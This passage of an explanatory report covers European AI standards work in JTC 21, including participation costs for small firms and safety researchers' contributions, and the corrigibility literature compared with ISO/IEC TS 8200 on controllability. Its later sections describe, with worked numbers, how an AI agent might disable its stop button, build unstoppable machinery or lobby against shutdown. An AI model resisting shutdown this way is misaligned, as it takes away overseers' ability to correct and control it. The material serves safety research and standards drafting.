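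Even if the real fee were twice as high, a full exemption would save only 15% of the total. A firm that follows more than one subject would save more, because several national bodies charge separately for each committee. For other firms, help with travel can be worth more than free membership. Cyprus pays small firms' representatives €600 for each European meeting they attend in person, or €1,200 for the two in the example.

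Joining those two meetings online would save up to €4,280 in fares, hotels and working time, more than four times the assumed fee. The person would still have to set aside time for the meetings and would miss the conversations during breaks, where people often learn what another delegation could accept.

Labour makes up 80% of the total cost. One of the firm's five people does all 160 hours, or four full working weeks, which is consistent with the micro-enterprises' answers about time. Larger grants exist. The European Commission's survey report mentions a German programme, WIPANO, that gives small firms up to €45,000 if they actively participate in standards committees. The full amount would cover more than three years of the costs in the table if the programme paid for all of them.

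A firm could instead spend two working days commenting during the public enquiry, at a cost of €960. In several countries, including the United Kingdom and Ireland, it can read and comment on drafts for free. The money is well spent if the committee acts on the comments before publication, but under the measures of October 2025 the committee may defer them to the next edition.

### Representation through associations

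An association can share the cost of one expert among thousands of firms. Small Business Standards has 22 member associations and receives money from the EU and the EFTA states (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). In 2024 it appointed 68 experts, who together followed 364 standards projects. It issues a call for experts every year, and someone from a small firm can apply to represent small firms in general, with financial support. Its role is based on Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standards. As an organisation under Annex III of that law, it may join any CEN or CENELEC technical committee as an observer and any working group as an expert, without a national body's nomination.

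Since 2023, these experts have had to answer 21 questions about each enquiry draft they follow, to test whether a small firm could use it. They submitted 64 completed tests in 2024, of which 53 rated the document as good for small firms, 11 as average and none as poor. The experts had often helped to write the texts they were judging, which may have raised the scores. Their criticisms, which are more informative than the scores, were of unclear language, staff training that a standard made necessary, and too many references to other standards, each of which a firm may also have to obtain and read.

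The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, has a liaison with JTC 21. According to the alliance's *DIGITAL SME signs a liaison agreement with CEN-CENELEC’s JTC21 on Artificial Intelligence*, the liaison gives it access to all working documents and lets it propose texts for the committee to develop. The alliance asks its members to send it points to raise, which may be the easiest way for a firm of five to reach the committee before the public enquiry.

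Small firms and large companies sometimes want the same thing from the committee. In *AI Standardisation Request*, its response to the Commission's draft request, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance objected to the number of new standards and asked the drafters to reuse existing ones, such as ISO/IEC 25012 on data quality. Large companies also wanted JTC 21 to reuse an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The alliance did not want lighter rules on record-keeping, however, and asked that providers keep a system's logs for as long as anyone affected might need them to defend their rights.

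The alliance also asked the standards bodies to consider what conformity tests would cost in practice, since small firms may be unable to run tests that need large data sets. Anyone proposing a safety requirement with a test should expect the same question. If a standard required 200 shutdown trials, a small firm would know exactly what to do but would have to pay for the trials, and a large provider could spread that cost over many more customers.

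### The right of opinion

In 2024, CEN and CENELEC gave Annex III organisations, such as Small Business Standards, a "right of opinion". Under the rules set out in *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a CEN-CENELEC presentation for committee officers, they can register a favourable or unfavourable opinion on a draft at the public enquiry and again at the formal vote. The opinion does not count as a vote, but the national bodies can see it while the ballot is open, and it appears alongside the results.

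In the same presentation, ETUC, the trade union confederation and also an Annex III organisation, called the right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". In its view the opinion does little more than highlight a position, and ETUC makes very limited use of it. Only the national bodies vote, and ETUC does not have an expert to argue its case in each of the 34 CEN and CENELEC countries. It has roughly 14 to 17 experts active in technical committees altogether. ETUC also described the business model of standards work as "pay to play", because a company can recover its costs through the products it sells, while a trade union has no such return.

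An unfavourable opinion could still affect a close ballot, for instance if a national body has no small firms on its mirror committee and no settled view of its own. But if the committee skips the formal vote, the organisation has only one chance to register an opinion. It would do better to get the clause changed in the working group beforehand, and to ask its member associations to lobby their national bodies.

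These rights do not extend to ISO and IEC. ECOS, the Annex III organisation for the environment, led a 2025 report for the High-Level Forum, *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation*. According to the report, an association must apply separately to each international committee it wants to join, and the committee then votes on whether to grant it a liaison. About 40% of the European standards cited in support of EU laws are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC texts. Small firms' representatives can comment when such a text reaches the European committee, but by then they are asking Europe to depart from wording that other countries have accepted.

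### What compliance costs young firms

A year of committee work costs much less than AI companies expect to spend on compliance. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations with 5 to about 4,000 staff, including the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. Companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. The researchers consider this a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000.

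*Making digital regulation work*, a short article on the OECD's AI website about the study, puts the annual cost for small firms higher, at about €200,000 or more. It doesn't break this figure down, so the study's separate figures for staff and certification are more useful.

These are all forecasts that the companies made before they could read a finished standard. Several did not know what evidence an auditor would accept. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know how to validate its performance. Companies in regulated fields such as medical devices felt better prepared, although some struggled to reconcile the AI Act with the rules they already followed. Vague standards can therefore be expensive for small firms, which have to pay someone to work out what a clause requires.

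The researchers also have interests in the matter. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, an investor in start-ups. The sample of 23 shows which costs companies worry about, but it doesn't support an average for the whole industry.

The companies also worried that they would have too little time to comply. They expected six to eight months between the publication of the standards and the date the duties applied, and said similar rules had often taken them more than 12 months to implement. The 16-month postponement of the first duties solves this problem only if the remaining standards appear soon, since a standard cited in autumn 2027 would leave even less time than the companies had feared.

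Only a small fraction of the companies took an active part in standards work. Most of the small and medium-sized ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly", and several called the discussions "one-sided". If committee work costs a firm €12,000 a year and compliance costs it €100,000, participation would have to cut compliance costs by 12% to pay for itself within the year. One clear clause could do that, and the saving would recur every year. But no firm can count on getting its clause accepted, and if it succeeds, its competitors benefit without attending any meetings. It may therefore make sense for a small firm to stay away even if small firms as a group would gain from having more people on the committee. This is a good argument for paying someone to represent them all.

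### The price of reading a standard

Kilian and colleagues put the usual price of a standard at €100 to €300. JTC 21 was working on about 35 documents at the time, so a complete set would cost between €3,500 and €10,500. Few providers would need all of them, but a firm may have to read a standard to find out whether it needs that one. The researchers fear that authorities will be suspicious of a company that relies on a legal opinion instead of the standards. If so, a company that can't afford the standards would be at a disadvantage, even though they are voluntary.

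Small firms have cheaper ways to read standards. CEN-CENELEC reports that the Estonian body rents out standards for €3 a day, that DIN makes its standards available in about 90 places, mostly university libraries, and that a Cypriot firm can get five standards a year for free through a government scheme. These offers help a firm decide whether a standard applies to it, but they are less useful to an engineer who needs the text for months while changing a product.

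The EU's Court of Justice changed the legal position in March 2024 with its *Public.Resource.Org* judgment. Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit that publishes laws and standards online, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. As Kilian and colleagues explain the reasoning, these standards are part of EU law because following them brings a presumption of conformity, while proving compliance another way, such as through expert opinions, may add cost and administrative difficulty. The public's right of access to EU documents therefore covers them, and the public interest in disclosure overrides the standards bodies' copyright. Kilian and colleagues conclude that harmonised standards must be available free of charge, so they expect companies' main costs to come from compliance work rather than from buying the texts.

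Some national bodies have responded with websites where people can read harmonised standards for free. Bulgaria's site opened in 2024 and gives registered users read-only access to some of them, and Latvia and Slovenia have similar services. EN 18286 has been cited since October 2026, so the Court's reasoning should apply to it too. That reasoning does not help a firm that wants to read a standard before it is cited, when the text could still change.

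ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 to protect their copyright in texts that form part of harmonised standards. Kilian and colleagues warn that, depending on the outcome, Europe could lose the international bodies' contributions. JTC 21 would then have to write more of its own text. Small firms would have more opportunities to influence that text, but also more meetings to attend.

### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

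Regulation 1025/2012 encourages national bodies to make it easier for small firms to take part in standards work, for example by giving them free access to drafts. But in the High-Level Forum's survey, only 54% of the national bodies provided free access to drafts under development. The Commission's proposed reform would place a firmer obligation on national bodies to include small firms.

The proposed free repositories would save a firm some or all of the €3,500 to €10,500 that a full set of AI standards costs. They would also reduce the income of the national bodies, many of which fund their work partly by selling standards. According to the survey, 52% of the national bodies are private organisations. If the bodies lost sales and no government made up the difference, they might raise the fees for joining committees. The small firms that help to write standards would then pay more so that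 others could read them for free. Austria's ban on participation fees would prevent this there, but the Austrian body would still have to replace the lost income.

The EESC, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, wants easier public access and more participation by small firms. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for adequate funding, training and simpler access to support that participation. Funding matters most for the five-person firm in the example, because the firm would still have to find 160 working hours a year even if a stronger duty on national bodies removed the €1,000 fee.

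## Independent safety researchers in the European committee

An independent researcher who joins JTC 21 has to put in about as many hours as the five-person firm, but has no product whose compliance costs might fall as a result. A few safety researchers have joined anyway, including Koen Holtman, who published research on corrigibility before he started writing text for standards.

### Holtman's way into the committee

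Holtman worked in industry before he turned to AI safety. According to his Center for Data Innovation author profile, he has a PhD in software design from Eindhoven University of Technology and was a systems architect in several industrial research organisations. He published *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), a workshop paper in which he noted that he was working independently and had neither sought nor received outside funding.

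By mid-2023 Holtman was an active member of JTC 21, although his posts and profiles don't give the date he joined or the national body that appointed him. He was also leading a team at AI Safety Camp (2023), an online programme where people try safety research together for a few months. He and seven team members turned findings from the academic literature into draft text for the AI Act's standards, mostly on risk management for general-purpose AI. Holtman and some outside collaborators who also sat in JTC 21 could then propose the text there, so the other team members could contribute without being nominated, paying a membership fee or attending committee meetings.

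The project grew into the AI Standards Lab. In December 2023, *Open positions* (Holtman, 2023) advertised two or three full-time research analyst jobs at $25 to $35 an hour, for 8 to 12 months. At 40 hours a week, each analyst would have cost roughly $35,000 to $73,000, and the lab was still looking for the money. Applicants did not have to live in the EU.

The Lab also took volunteers. *Research Volunteers*, its call for help, asked reviewers for two to five hours a week and writers for five to ten. Even two hours a week comes to about 100 hours a year, but volunteers can do this work in the evening, whereas committee meetings usually take place during working hours. The call also suggested that volunteers could use the Lab as a way into a formal standards body.

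### What a researcher has to change

The most obvious change is to the writing. The Lab gave its authors an internal style guide for turning research into "standards language". It told volunteers they needed a basic knowledge of AI and of safety or quality engineering, but did not have to be experts in the literature they were converting. An expert on corrigibility may therefore be less useful to a drafting group than someone who knows less about it but can write a clause an auditor could check.

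Proposed texts must also fit the scope of the AI Act. According to AI Safety Camp's summary, the team wanted its texts to reduce long-term and existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival), but wrote them to fit that scope. An expert who wants a standard to cover systems that resist shutdown, for example, has to explain how such a system could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

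JTC 21 also can't avoid the question of whose values AI should be aligned with, because somebody has to decide who must find a remaining risk acceptable. In comments on an online forum, Holtman wrote that many technical papers on aligning AI with human values ignore this question or give it a sentence or two. He recommended the literature on AI fairness, where he found the debate more vigorous and at times politically sophisticated.

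Another forum user had argued that AI safety standards face a serious obstacle, since nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe and experts disagree about what would count as proof. Holtman replied that this was a smaller problem than it seemed, because "deciding not to agree is always an option." If experts can't agree on any method for showing that a type of system is safe enough, the standard gives that system no way to comply, and a company legally obliged to comply must keep it off the EU market. He added that companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways, but that none of these would let them escape expert scrutiny.

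His argument works for a standard that sets a level of safety. It is much weaker for one that prescribes a process and lets the provider choose the level, since a provider could complete every step and still find the risk of a failed shutdown acceptable by its own criteria. A working group that can't agree may also drop a subject, although Pouget and colleagues note that the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission requested. If the group dropped the material on shutdown, a system that resists shutdown could conform as easily as one that doesn't. A researcher may therefore do better to accept a weak clause than to hold out for a strong one.

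### A catalogue for drafters to copy

The Lab's main public work is *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as large language models that can perform a broad range of tasks. Holtman is one of its six authors, and two others, Ariel Gil and Ze Shen Chin, had been in his team at AI Safety Camp.

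Each entry in the catalogue describes either a "risk source", which can give rise to a risk, or a "risk management measure", which is meant to lower one. An entry has a title and a short description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook. The description covers what the risk source or measure is, but not when anyone should act on it. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that a usable regulation needs both kinds of information, but they wanted to discuss them separately.

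The entry on documenting data, for example, says that "dataset collection, annotation, and maintenance processes can be documented in detail" and explains the benefits. A drafter could make this a recommendation by changing "can" to "should", or a requirement by writing "the provider shall document". The committee would still have to decide which providers this applies to and how much detail is enough, which are the questions companies are most likely to disagree about.

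Gipiškis and colleagues put the entries in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change them without naming the source. They also avoided copying significant passages from other works, so that a committee would not infringe someone else's copyright. Holtman had also argued for openness in his forum comments, writing that if he designed a better way to train AI systems, he would want to publish it widely so that more developers used it. Publishing first also lets outside colleagues look for mistakes, which they can't do once the text is part of a confidential working draft.

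The catalogue is meant as a checklist to make safety engineers less likely to overlook a risk. Pouget and colleagues name such checklists as one way for a standard to clarify the Act's risk management rules. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their catalogue is incomplete, and they mostly left out measures that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards already describe.

### From a worry about shutdown to an entry

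The catalogue has a chapter on AI agents, with sections on goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion. A separate appendix covers the supervision of autonomous systems. Unlike the public-domain part of the catalogue, the appendix has a licence that requires drafters to credit the source if they copy it.

One of the worries behind such material is that an advanced AI system might protect itself from being switched off, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Holtman wrote in the forum that he did not accept the assumption that advanced systems without this drive would be hard to build.

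An entry in the catalogue's format might read (the wording is invented): "Risk source: Resistance to shutdown. An AI agent can act to prevent an operator from switching it off, for example by starting a copy of itself on another server, because it cannot finish its task once it is off." Researchers who disagree about how often this will happen could all accept the entry, since it contains no claim about frequency. Gipiškis and colleagues state that the risks in their catalogue are not all equally likely or severe.

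If a committee copied this entry into a standard unchanged, the entry would reach the second of the five steps, where the risk is listed but nobody is required to act on it. To get further, the committee would have to agree on what a provider must do about the risk.

That is harder because of how the EU defines the "state of the art", which providers must take into account. The Commission's standardisation request defines it as good practice based on consolidated findings, which does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Gipiškis and colleagues believe that knowledge of the risk sources in their catalogue is already part of the state of the art. But they label some of the measures "experimental", because little is known about their drawbacks or because the researchers who proposed them consider them unfinished. A standard could therefore name resistance to shutdown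 as a risk well before it could require a particular method of building a corrigible system. A requirement that the provider test whether the system stops when told to would be easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on any one method.

### James Gealy and SaferAI

James Gealy came to the same committee from the space industry. According to his profile on the OECD's AI website, he worked in the United States and Europe for fifteen years, during which he trained satellite operators and helped test and launch spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station. He later helped defence contractors improve the cybersecurity of the equipment they use to test spacecraft. He is now head of standardisation at SaferAI, a non-profit.

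James Gealy is co-project leader of JTC 21's standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. This gives him more direct influence over the text than ordinary working group members have, although he still needs the other experts' consensus. He also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an international technical specification on benchmarking large language models and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. He leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. At this stage, experts discuss what a future standard might cover, so it is a good time to raise a neglected subject.

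Holtman and Gealy both spent years in industry before they joined the committee, and that experience may matter more than their AI research. The draft Gealy co-leads is based on established product-safety practice. Someone who has tested spacecraft has probably already worked with hazards, test plans and residual risk (the risk that remains after safety measures), while a machine-learning researcher may have to learn these terms first.

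SaferAI's representatives also attended the committee's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, which had around 200 registered participants. ETUC reports that they came as members of national delegations, while Annex III organisations and several other non-profits, such as 5Rights, took part under their own names. Because speakers at meetings are identified only by name and country, other participants may not have known that a delegate worked for SaferAI.

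### Who pays for an unpaid expert

A salaried position such as Gealy's is one way to pay for committee work. Another is a fellowship from StandICT.eu, the EU-funded programme that also supported Emilia Tantar of Black Swan LUX. These fellowships go to European experts who contribute to information technology standards.

StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows* (2023) describes the first of nine calls for applications in the programme's current phase. The call was open from May to July 2023 and received 105 applications. StandICT.eu funded 35 of them for a total of €321,000, or about €9,200 each on average. Ten of the fellowships were for work on AI.

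At the €60 an hour assumed for the five-person firm, €9,200 would pay for about 153 of the 160 hours in that example, but would leave nothing for fares or hotels. For a researcher who takes part in the evenings and on holidays, it could pay for all the travel and part of the lost income. It would not replace a year's salary, so a fellow would still need another job or savings.

About 70% of the fellows had already held a StandICT.eu fellowship. This probably helps the committees, because experience is valuable and a project takes years. It also means only about ten of the 35 grants went to newcomers, although the figures don't include how many newcomers applied.

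Isabel Barberá received a fellowship in the seventh call. According to StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21*, her main task is to support two of the committee's standards, on risk management and cybersecurity. The programme asks fellows how their work will affect small firms, and Barberá answered that the standards should be practical and proportionate for organisations of all sizes. Her page does not give the amount or length of the grant.

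Fellows also have to account for their work in a report that the programme publishes on each call. They explain their role, whether their project led to a proposal for a standard and what remains to be done. The accounts from the first call include one about logging under the AI Act and one about AI cybersecurity standards. Fellows assess their own work and must keep drafts confidential, but their accounts are among the few public records of what an individual expert did in a committee.

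The European Commission funds the fellowships, and it also requested the AI Act standards and will assess them. A fellow is therefore independent of large companies but less independent of the Commission.

### What the draft standard contains

Barberá and Gealy both work on the risk management standard, which is also the closest match for the texts Holtman's team wrote. According to DIN's project page *AI Risk Management*, the work began in April 2024 in Working Group 2, which also drafted EN 18286. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to public enquiry in May 2026 as prEN 18228. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it in spring 2027, a little over half a year before the first duties for high-risk systems apply.

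Suppose a firm sells software that decides which ambulance goes to which emergency. Under the draft, the firm first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It describes the software's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates how likely each is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with its criteria and reduces the risks that are too high. It then checks that its measures work and judges the remaining risks, both individually and overall. Once the software is in use, the firm monitors its performance and acts on what it learns.

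Annex A of the draft gives examples of hazards and traces each through a risk scenario and a hazardous situation to a harm. Resistance to shutdown could be expressed in the same form, as in this invented example:

| Stage | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The dispatch software restarts itself after an operator has shut it down. |
| Risk scenario | A dispatcher shuts it down because it is sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, and starts directing the crews by radio. |
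| Hazardous situation | The crews receive instructions from both the dispatcher and the software. |
| Harm | An ambulance arrives late and the patient dies. |

The annex is informative, so an example there is on the second step. It could still have some practical effect, because a firm might find it hard to explain to an auditor why it ignored a hazard listed in the standard. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the firm could conclude that a restart is unlikely enough to accept.

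None of the titles in the detailed contents list in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions shutdown, loss of control or corrigibility. The text may still cover them, since the titles describe steps of a process and hardly any name a particular risk. The free sample of the draft ends among the definitions, so checking whether Annex A includes a system that resists being stopped requires the full text. A requirement for a stop function would fit better in prEN 18229-1, a companion draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which prEN 18228 cites as necessary for its own application.

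Bisconti and Galisai offer a reason for leaving out risk levels. A standard for every kind of AI system can prescribe methods and documents, but an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They suggest setting the limits in separate standards for each sector. On this view, a rule that software must stop within five seconds belongs in a standard for emergency dispatch. Researchers who want such a rule would have to repeat their work in several committees, many of which probably have no AI safety researchers.

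### What can be shown about influence

Holtman, Gealy and Barberá had access to the committee, and Gealy has a leading role in writing the risk management standard. It is much harder to show that any of them changed the standard's wording. Whatever Holtman and his collaborators submitted to JTC 21 is among the committee's confidential working documents. The nearest public substitute is the 2024 catalogue, which readers can compare with the public parts of the draft.

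| Subject | Gipiškis and colleagues | CEN-CENELEC's draft | Another possible origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | The same | The AI Act |
| State of the art | The Commission's definition, which does not necessarily include experimental research | Almost the same wording | The Commission's request |
| Lists of risks | Seven chapters, usable as a checklist | Annex A, with examples of hazards | Lists in earlier ISO/IEC standards |
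| Term for what can cause harm | Risk source | Hazard | Earlier product-safety standards |
| Who judges acceptability | Not the provider's engineers or managers alone | The provider, using objective criteria | The AI Act, which leaves the question open |

The similarities are weak evidence of influence, because each has another plausible explanation. Gipiškis and colleagues chose terms close to those of the AI Act, and the drafters had to follow the same law. Annex A may draw on the Lab's checklists, but ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards already listed risk sources or measures.

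The differences don't rule out influence either. Gipiškis and colleagues note that some standards use "hazard" for essentially the same thing as "risk source", and say they have no strong opinion about which term to use. A drafter could have taken an entry from the catalogue and changed the word.

The most interesting difference is in how acceptability is judged. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that under the AI Act, the moral part of this judgement should include finding out what society as a whole finds acceptable. In the draft, the provider sets the criteria, but a clause covers how to establish them and annexes cover fundamental rights and objective evidence, so a provider probably can't choose whatever level suits it. If the clause also requires the provider to consult the people affected, the draft is close to what Gipiškis and colleagues wanted.

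The two texts also differ in scope, which limits the comparison. The catalogue is mainly about general-purpose models, while the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems. The catalogue was also written for the separate code of practice that covers the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Some of its entries may therefore have been outside the scope of prEN 18228.

A reader with the full draft could look for unusual phrases that also appear in the catalogue, but a match would not show who proposed them. The public-domain licence lets any expert, including one from a large company, submit the Lab's text without naming the Lab. This makes the text easier to use, but it also makes it harder for the Lab to prove its influence when it has to convince funders that its work matters. The working group's successive drafts and the comments on them would be better evidence, but they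 are confidential.

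## Corrigibility and the international standard on controllability

JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, but the paper that defined corrigibility is public, and so are the first pages of the closest ISO/IEC document. That document covers "controllability", the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in an AI system's functioning. Corrigibility and controllability overlap enough that a committee could easily mistake one for the other.

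### What a corrigible system does

Three of the four researchers who defined corrigibility worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at the University of Oxford. MIRI announced their work in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and a workshop published it the following January. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four things that a corrigible system must do at minimum.

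A corrigible household robot that is halfway through the washing-up must tolerate its owner's attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate the owner. If its stop button breaks, it should tend to repair the button, or at least tell the owner. If it builds a second robot or rewrites its own software, the owner must still be able to stop and correct the result.

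A capable system would not do these things by default. If the robot always picks the action that leads to the most clean dishes, it has a reason to avoid the stop button, because a shutdown would mean fewer clean dishes. It has this reason even if it works out that its designers meant to give it a different goal, since changing its goal would also mean fewer clean dishes.

Soares and colleagues rejected two simple remedies. Designers could penalise the robot for deceiving people, but it would have a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They could also leave the robot unsure of its goal, so that it learns from people what they want. But in the paper's example, a system that learns how to maximise people's inner satisfaction finds out which drugs work best, and still resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

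To make the problem precise, they reduced it to a shutdown button and three moments in time: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They then looked for a goal that would meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent this.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
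4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, it pursues its normal goal.

### A stop button in numbers

Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if somebody presses its stop button, and estimates a 30% chance of that. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Disabling it takes time and materials worth 2 but guarantees that the agent keeps running, so it is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The agent therefore disables the button. It would do so whenever the time and materials were worth less than 3, the loss it expects from leaving the button alone (30% of 10).

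A fixed reward for shutting down solves the problem only if the amount is right. With a reward of 2, leaving the button alone is worth 7.6, so the agent still disables it. With a reward of 15, leaving it alone is worth 11.5, but if the agent can press the button itself for a penalty of 2, doing so is worth 13, so it presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. They add that an agent with too high a reward, if it can't reach the button, might deliberately do harm so that somebody else presses it.

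They then examined a correction, based on an idea of Armstrong's, that the agent works out afresh for every action it considers:

*f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]*

Here *a* is the action, *U_N* scores outcomes by the normal goal, *U_S* scores them by the shutdown goal, and *E* is the expected value. The agent receives the correction *f(a)* if somebody presses the button. In the example, the correction is 10 − 0 = 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 10. Disabling it is still worth 8, and so is pressing it. The agent has become indifferent to the button and won't use any resources to influence it. If continuing to run becomes worth 50, the correction also rises to 50, whereas a fixed reward would be much too low.

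### What indifference does not secure

An indifferent agent has no incentive to ensure that the things it builds can be stopped. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. A version that obeys the stop button gives it a value of 9.9, and a slightly quicker version that ignores the button gives it 10. If somebody presses the button, the quicker version carries on and causes damage that the shutdown goal scores at −100. But the correction for that version is 10 − (−100) = 110, which brings the total back to 10. Since 10 is more than 9.9, the agent builds machinery that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues show that it would not give up even the smallest amount of value to avoid this.

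The agent can also use the button to avoid bad news. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same value when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment so that somebody shuts it down.

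Even "shut down" is hard to define. An agent constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of all its machinery at once, but dismantling the building first could take days. Soares and colleagues concluded that corrigibility was still an unsolved problem and that their own conditions for it might conflict, since an agent that works to ensure its successors can be shut down is no longer pursuing only its normal goal.

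### Holtman's car factory

Koen Holtman, who later joined JTC 21, claimed in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* to have met all five conditions. He simulated an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gains 2 points for each petrol car it builds until the public presses a button to end petrol car production, and loses 2 points for each one it builds afterwards. It always gains 1 point for an electric car. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby the public to press the button earlier or later than they otherwise would.

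Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to. Holtman's correction resembles the earlier one, and with it the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power he compared. The main difference is where he put the agent's goal. In the 2015 model, nothing in the world can alter the goal, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman stored the goal inside the simulated world, where it can be damaged, which gave the agent a reason to protect it, including the part about shutting down.

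Holtman also added a sixth condition, that the agent must look after the equipment it will need to shut down successfully. In one simulation, a fault was going to disable electric car production, and preventing it meant giving up one car. The agent with only the correction let the fault happen, because it planned as if nobody would press the button. When he added a large penalty for losing the means to do reasonably well after a shutdown, the agent prevented the fault.

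Holtman's solution to the problem of unstoppable machinery is less complete. With the penalty, the agent avoided building a second petrol car line that ignored stop signals. But it had no reason to avoid an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counted finished cars. His proof assumes that advanced agents will generally have an incentive to keep control of whatever they build. This is plausible, since an agent may need to change its plans later, but the 2015 attempt failed on this point.

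The results also depend on what the agent's world contains. When a magical cat offered the agent six petrol cars to give up its correction, the agent accepted and began to lobby. It also pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised production by even 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to tamper with. In one of his designs, an operations centre keeps sending the agent permission to continue, signed with a secret key that the agent doesn't have, and the agent treats silence as a stop command. Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe because a broken connection stops the agent.

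In a second version of the paper, Holtman reports that he had since found an agent that provably met all these conditions and was still less corrigible than one would like. A mathematical proof shows only that an agent meets the listed conditions, which may leave out something people care about. The definition of corrigibility has also kept changing. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. This description doesn't involve a button, but somebody would have to decide which influence is inappropriate.

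### Control as ISO and IEC describe it

ISO and IEC published TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, in April 2024. It offers a framework for any organisation that develops or uses AI systems, at any stage of a system's life. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing or not yet ready for a full international standard.

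Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it can show a controller its current state well enough for the controller to act, and if it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions to move from one state to another. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so one program could control another. A state is a stage of operation, such as "running" or "paused". It counts as safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and as unsafe if its safety is uncertain.

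In the earlier ambulance dispatch example, the dispatcher takes control from the software by taking over a set of "control points", the parts of the system's interface where controls can be applied, such as a switch. TS 8200 calls this "engagement of control" and calls releasing the points "disengagement". The transfer changes only who may give instructions, so the dispatcher still has to give one. ISO/IEC warn that both sides can be uncertain during a transfer, so ambulance crews might receive instructions from both the dispatcher and the software. A transfer also takes time and energy, and ideally it stays within reasonable limits and causes little interruption.

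Designers have to plan the states in advance. ISO/IEC recommend that each state last long enough to be tested, that qualified people be able to observe it, for example in a log, and that a defined set of operations lead to it. These recommendations suit a dispatch program with a few modes, but they are much harder to apply to an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, because its designers can't list in advance everything it might be doing.

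### Who wrote it

The public record identifies the committee and working group responsible for the standard, but not the project's editor or any other individual. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee's account of SC 42's work, SC 42 agreed at its meeting of April and May 2021 to put the proposal to a ballot. It also set up a liaison with Small Business Standards at that meeting, so small firms had a representative from about the time the project began. BSI's copy of the proposal, posted for public comment, doesn't name a proposer. The published text credits only SC 42, and ISO/IEC's draft of the same title (2023) adds that the work belonged to Working Group 3, which deals with trustworthiness.

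TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's terminology standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1 identifies Wei Wei of the German delegation as that standard's editor in 2020. Anyone who wanted the definition to cover resistance would therefore have had to start with the terminology standard, before TS 8200 existed.

The published introduction is worded more softly than the proposal. In BSI's copy of the proposal, a transfer of control "should be easily executable" and its effectiveness "needs to be tested". In the final text, a transfer "ideally" stays within reasonable limits, and its effectiveness "can be tested". This may only reflect drafting conventions, since an introduction doesn't set requirements. But the published text is broader about whose safety matters. The proposal referred to "end-users", while the published text also mentions "other persons", such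 as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

### Comparing the two ideas

The table sets the four minimum demands of corrigibility beside the nearest material in the public part of TS 8200.

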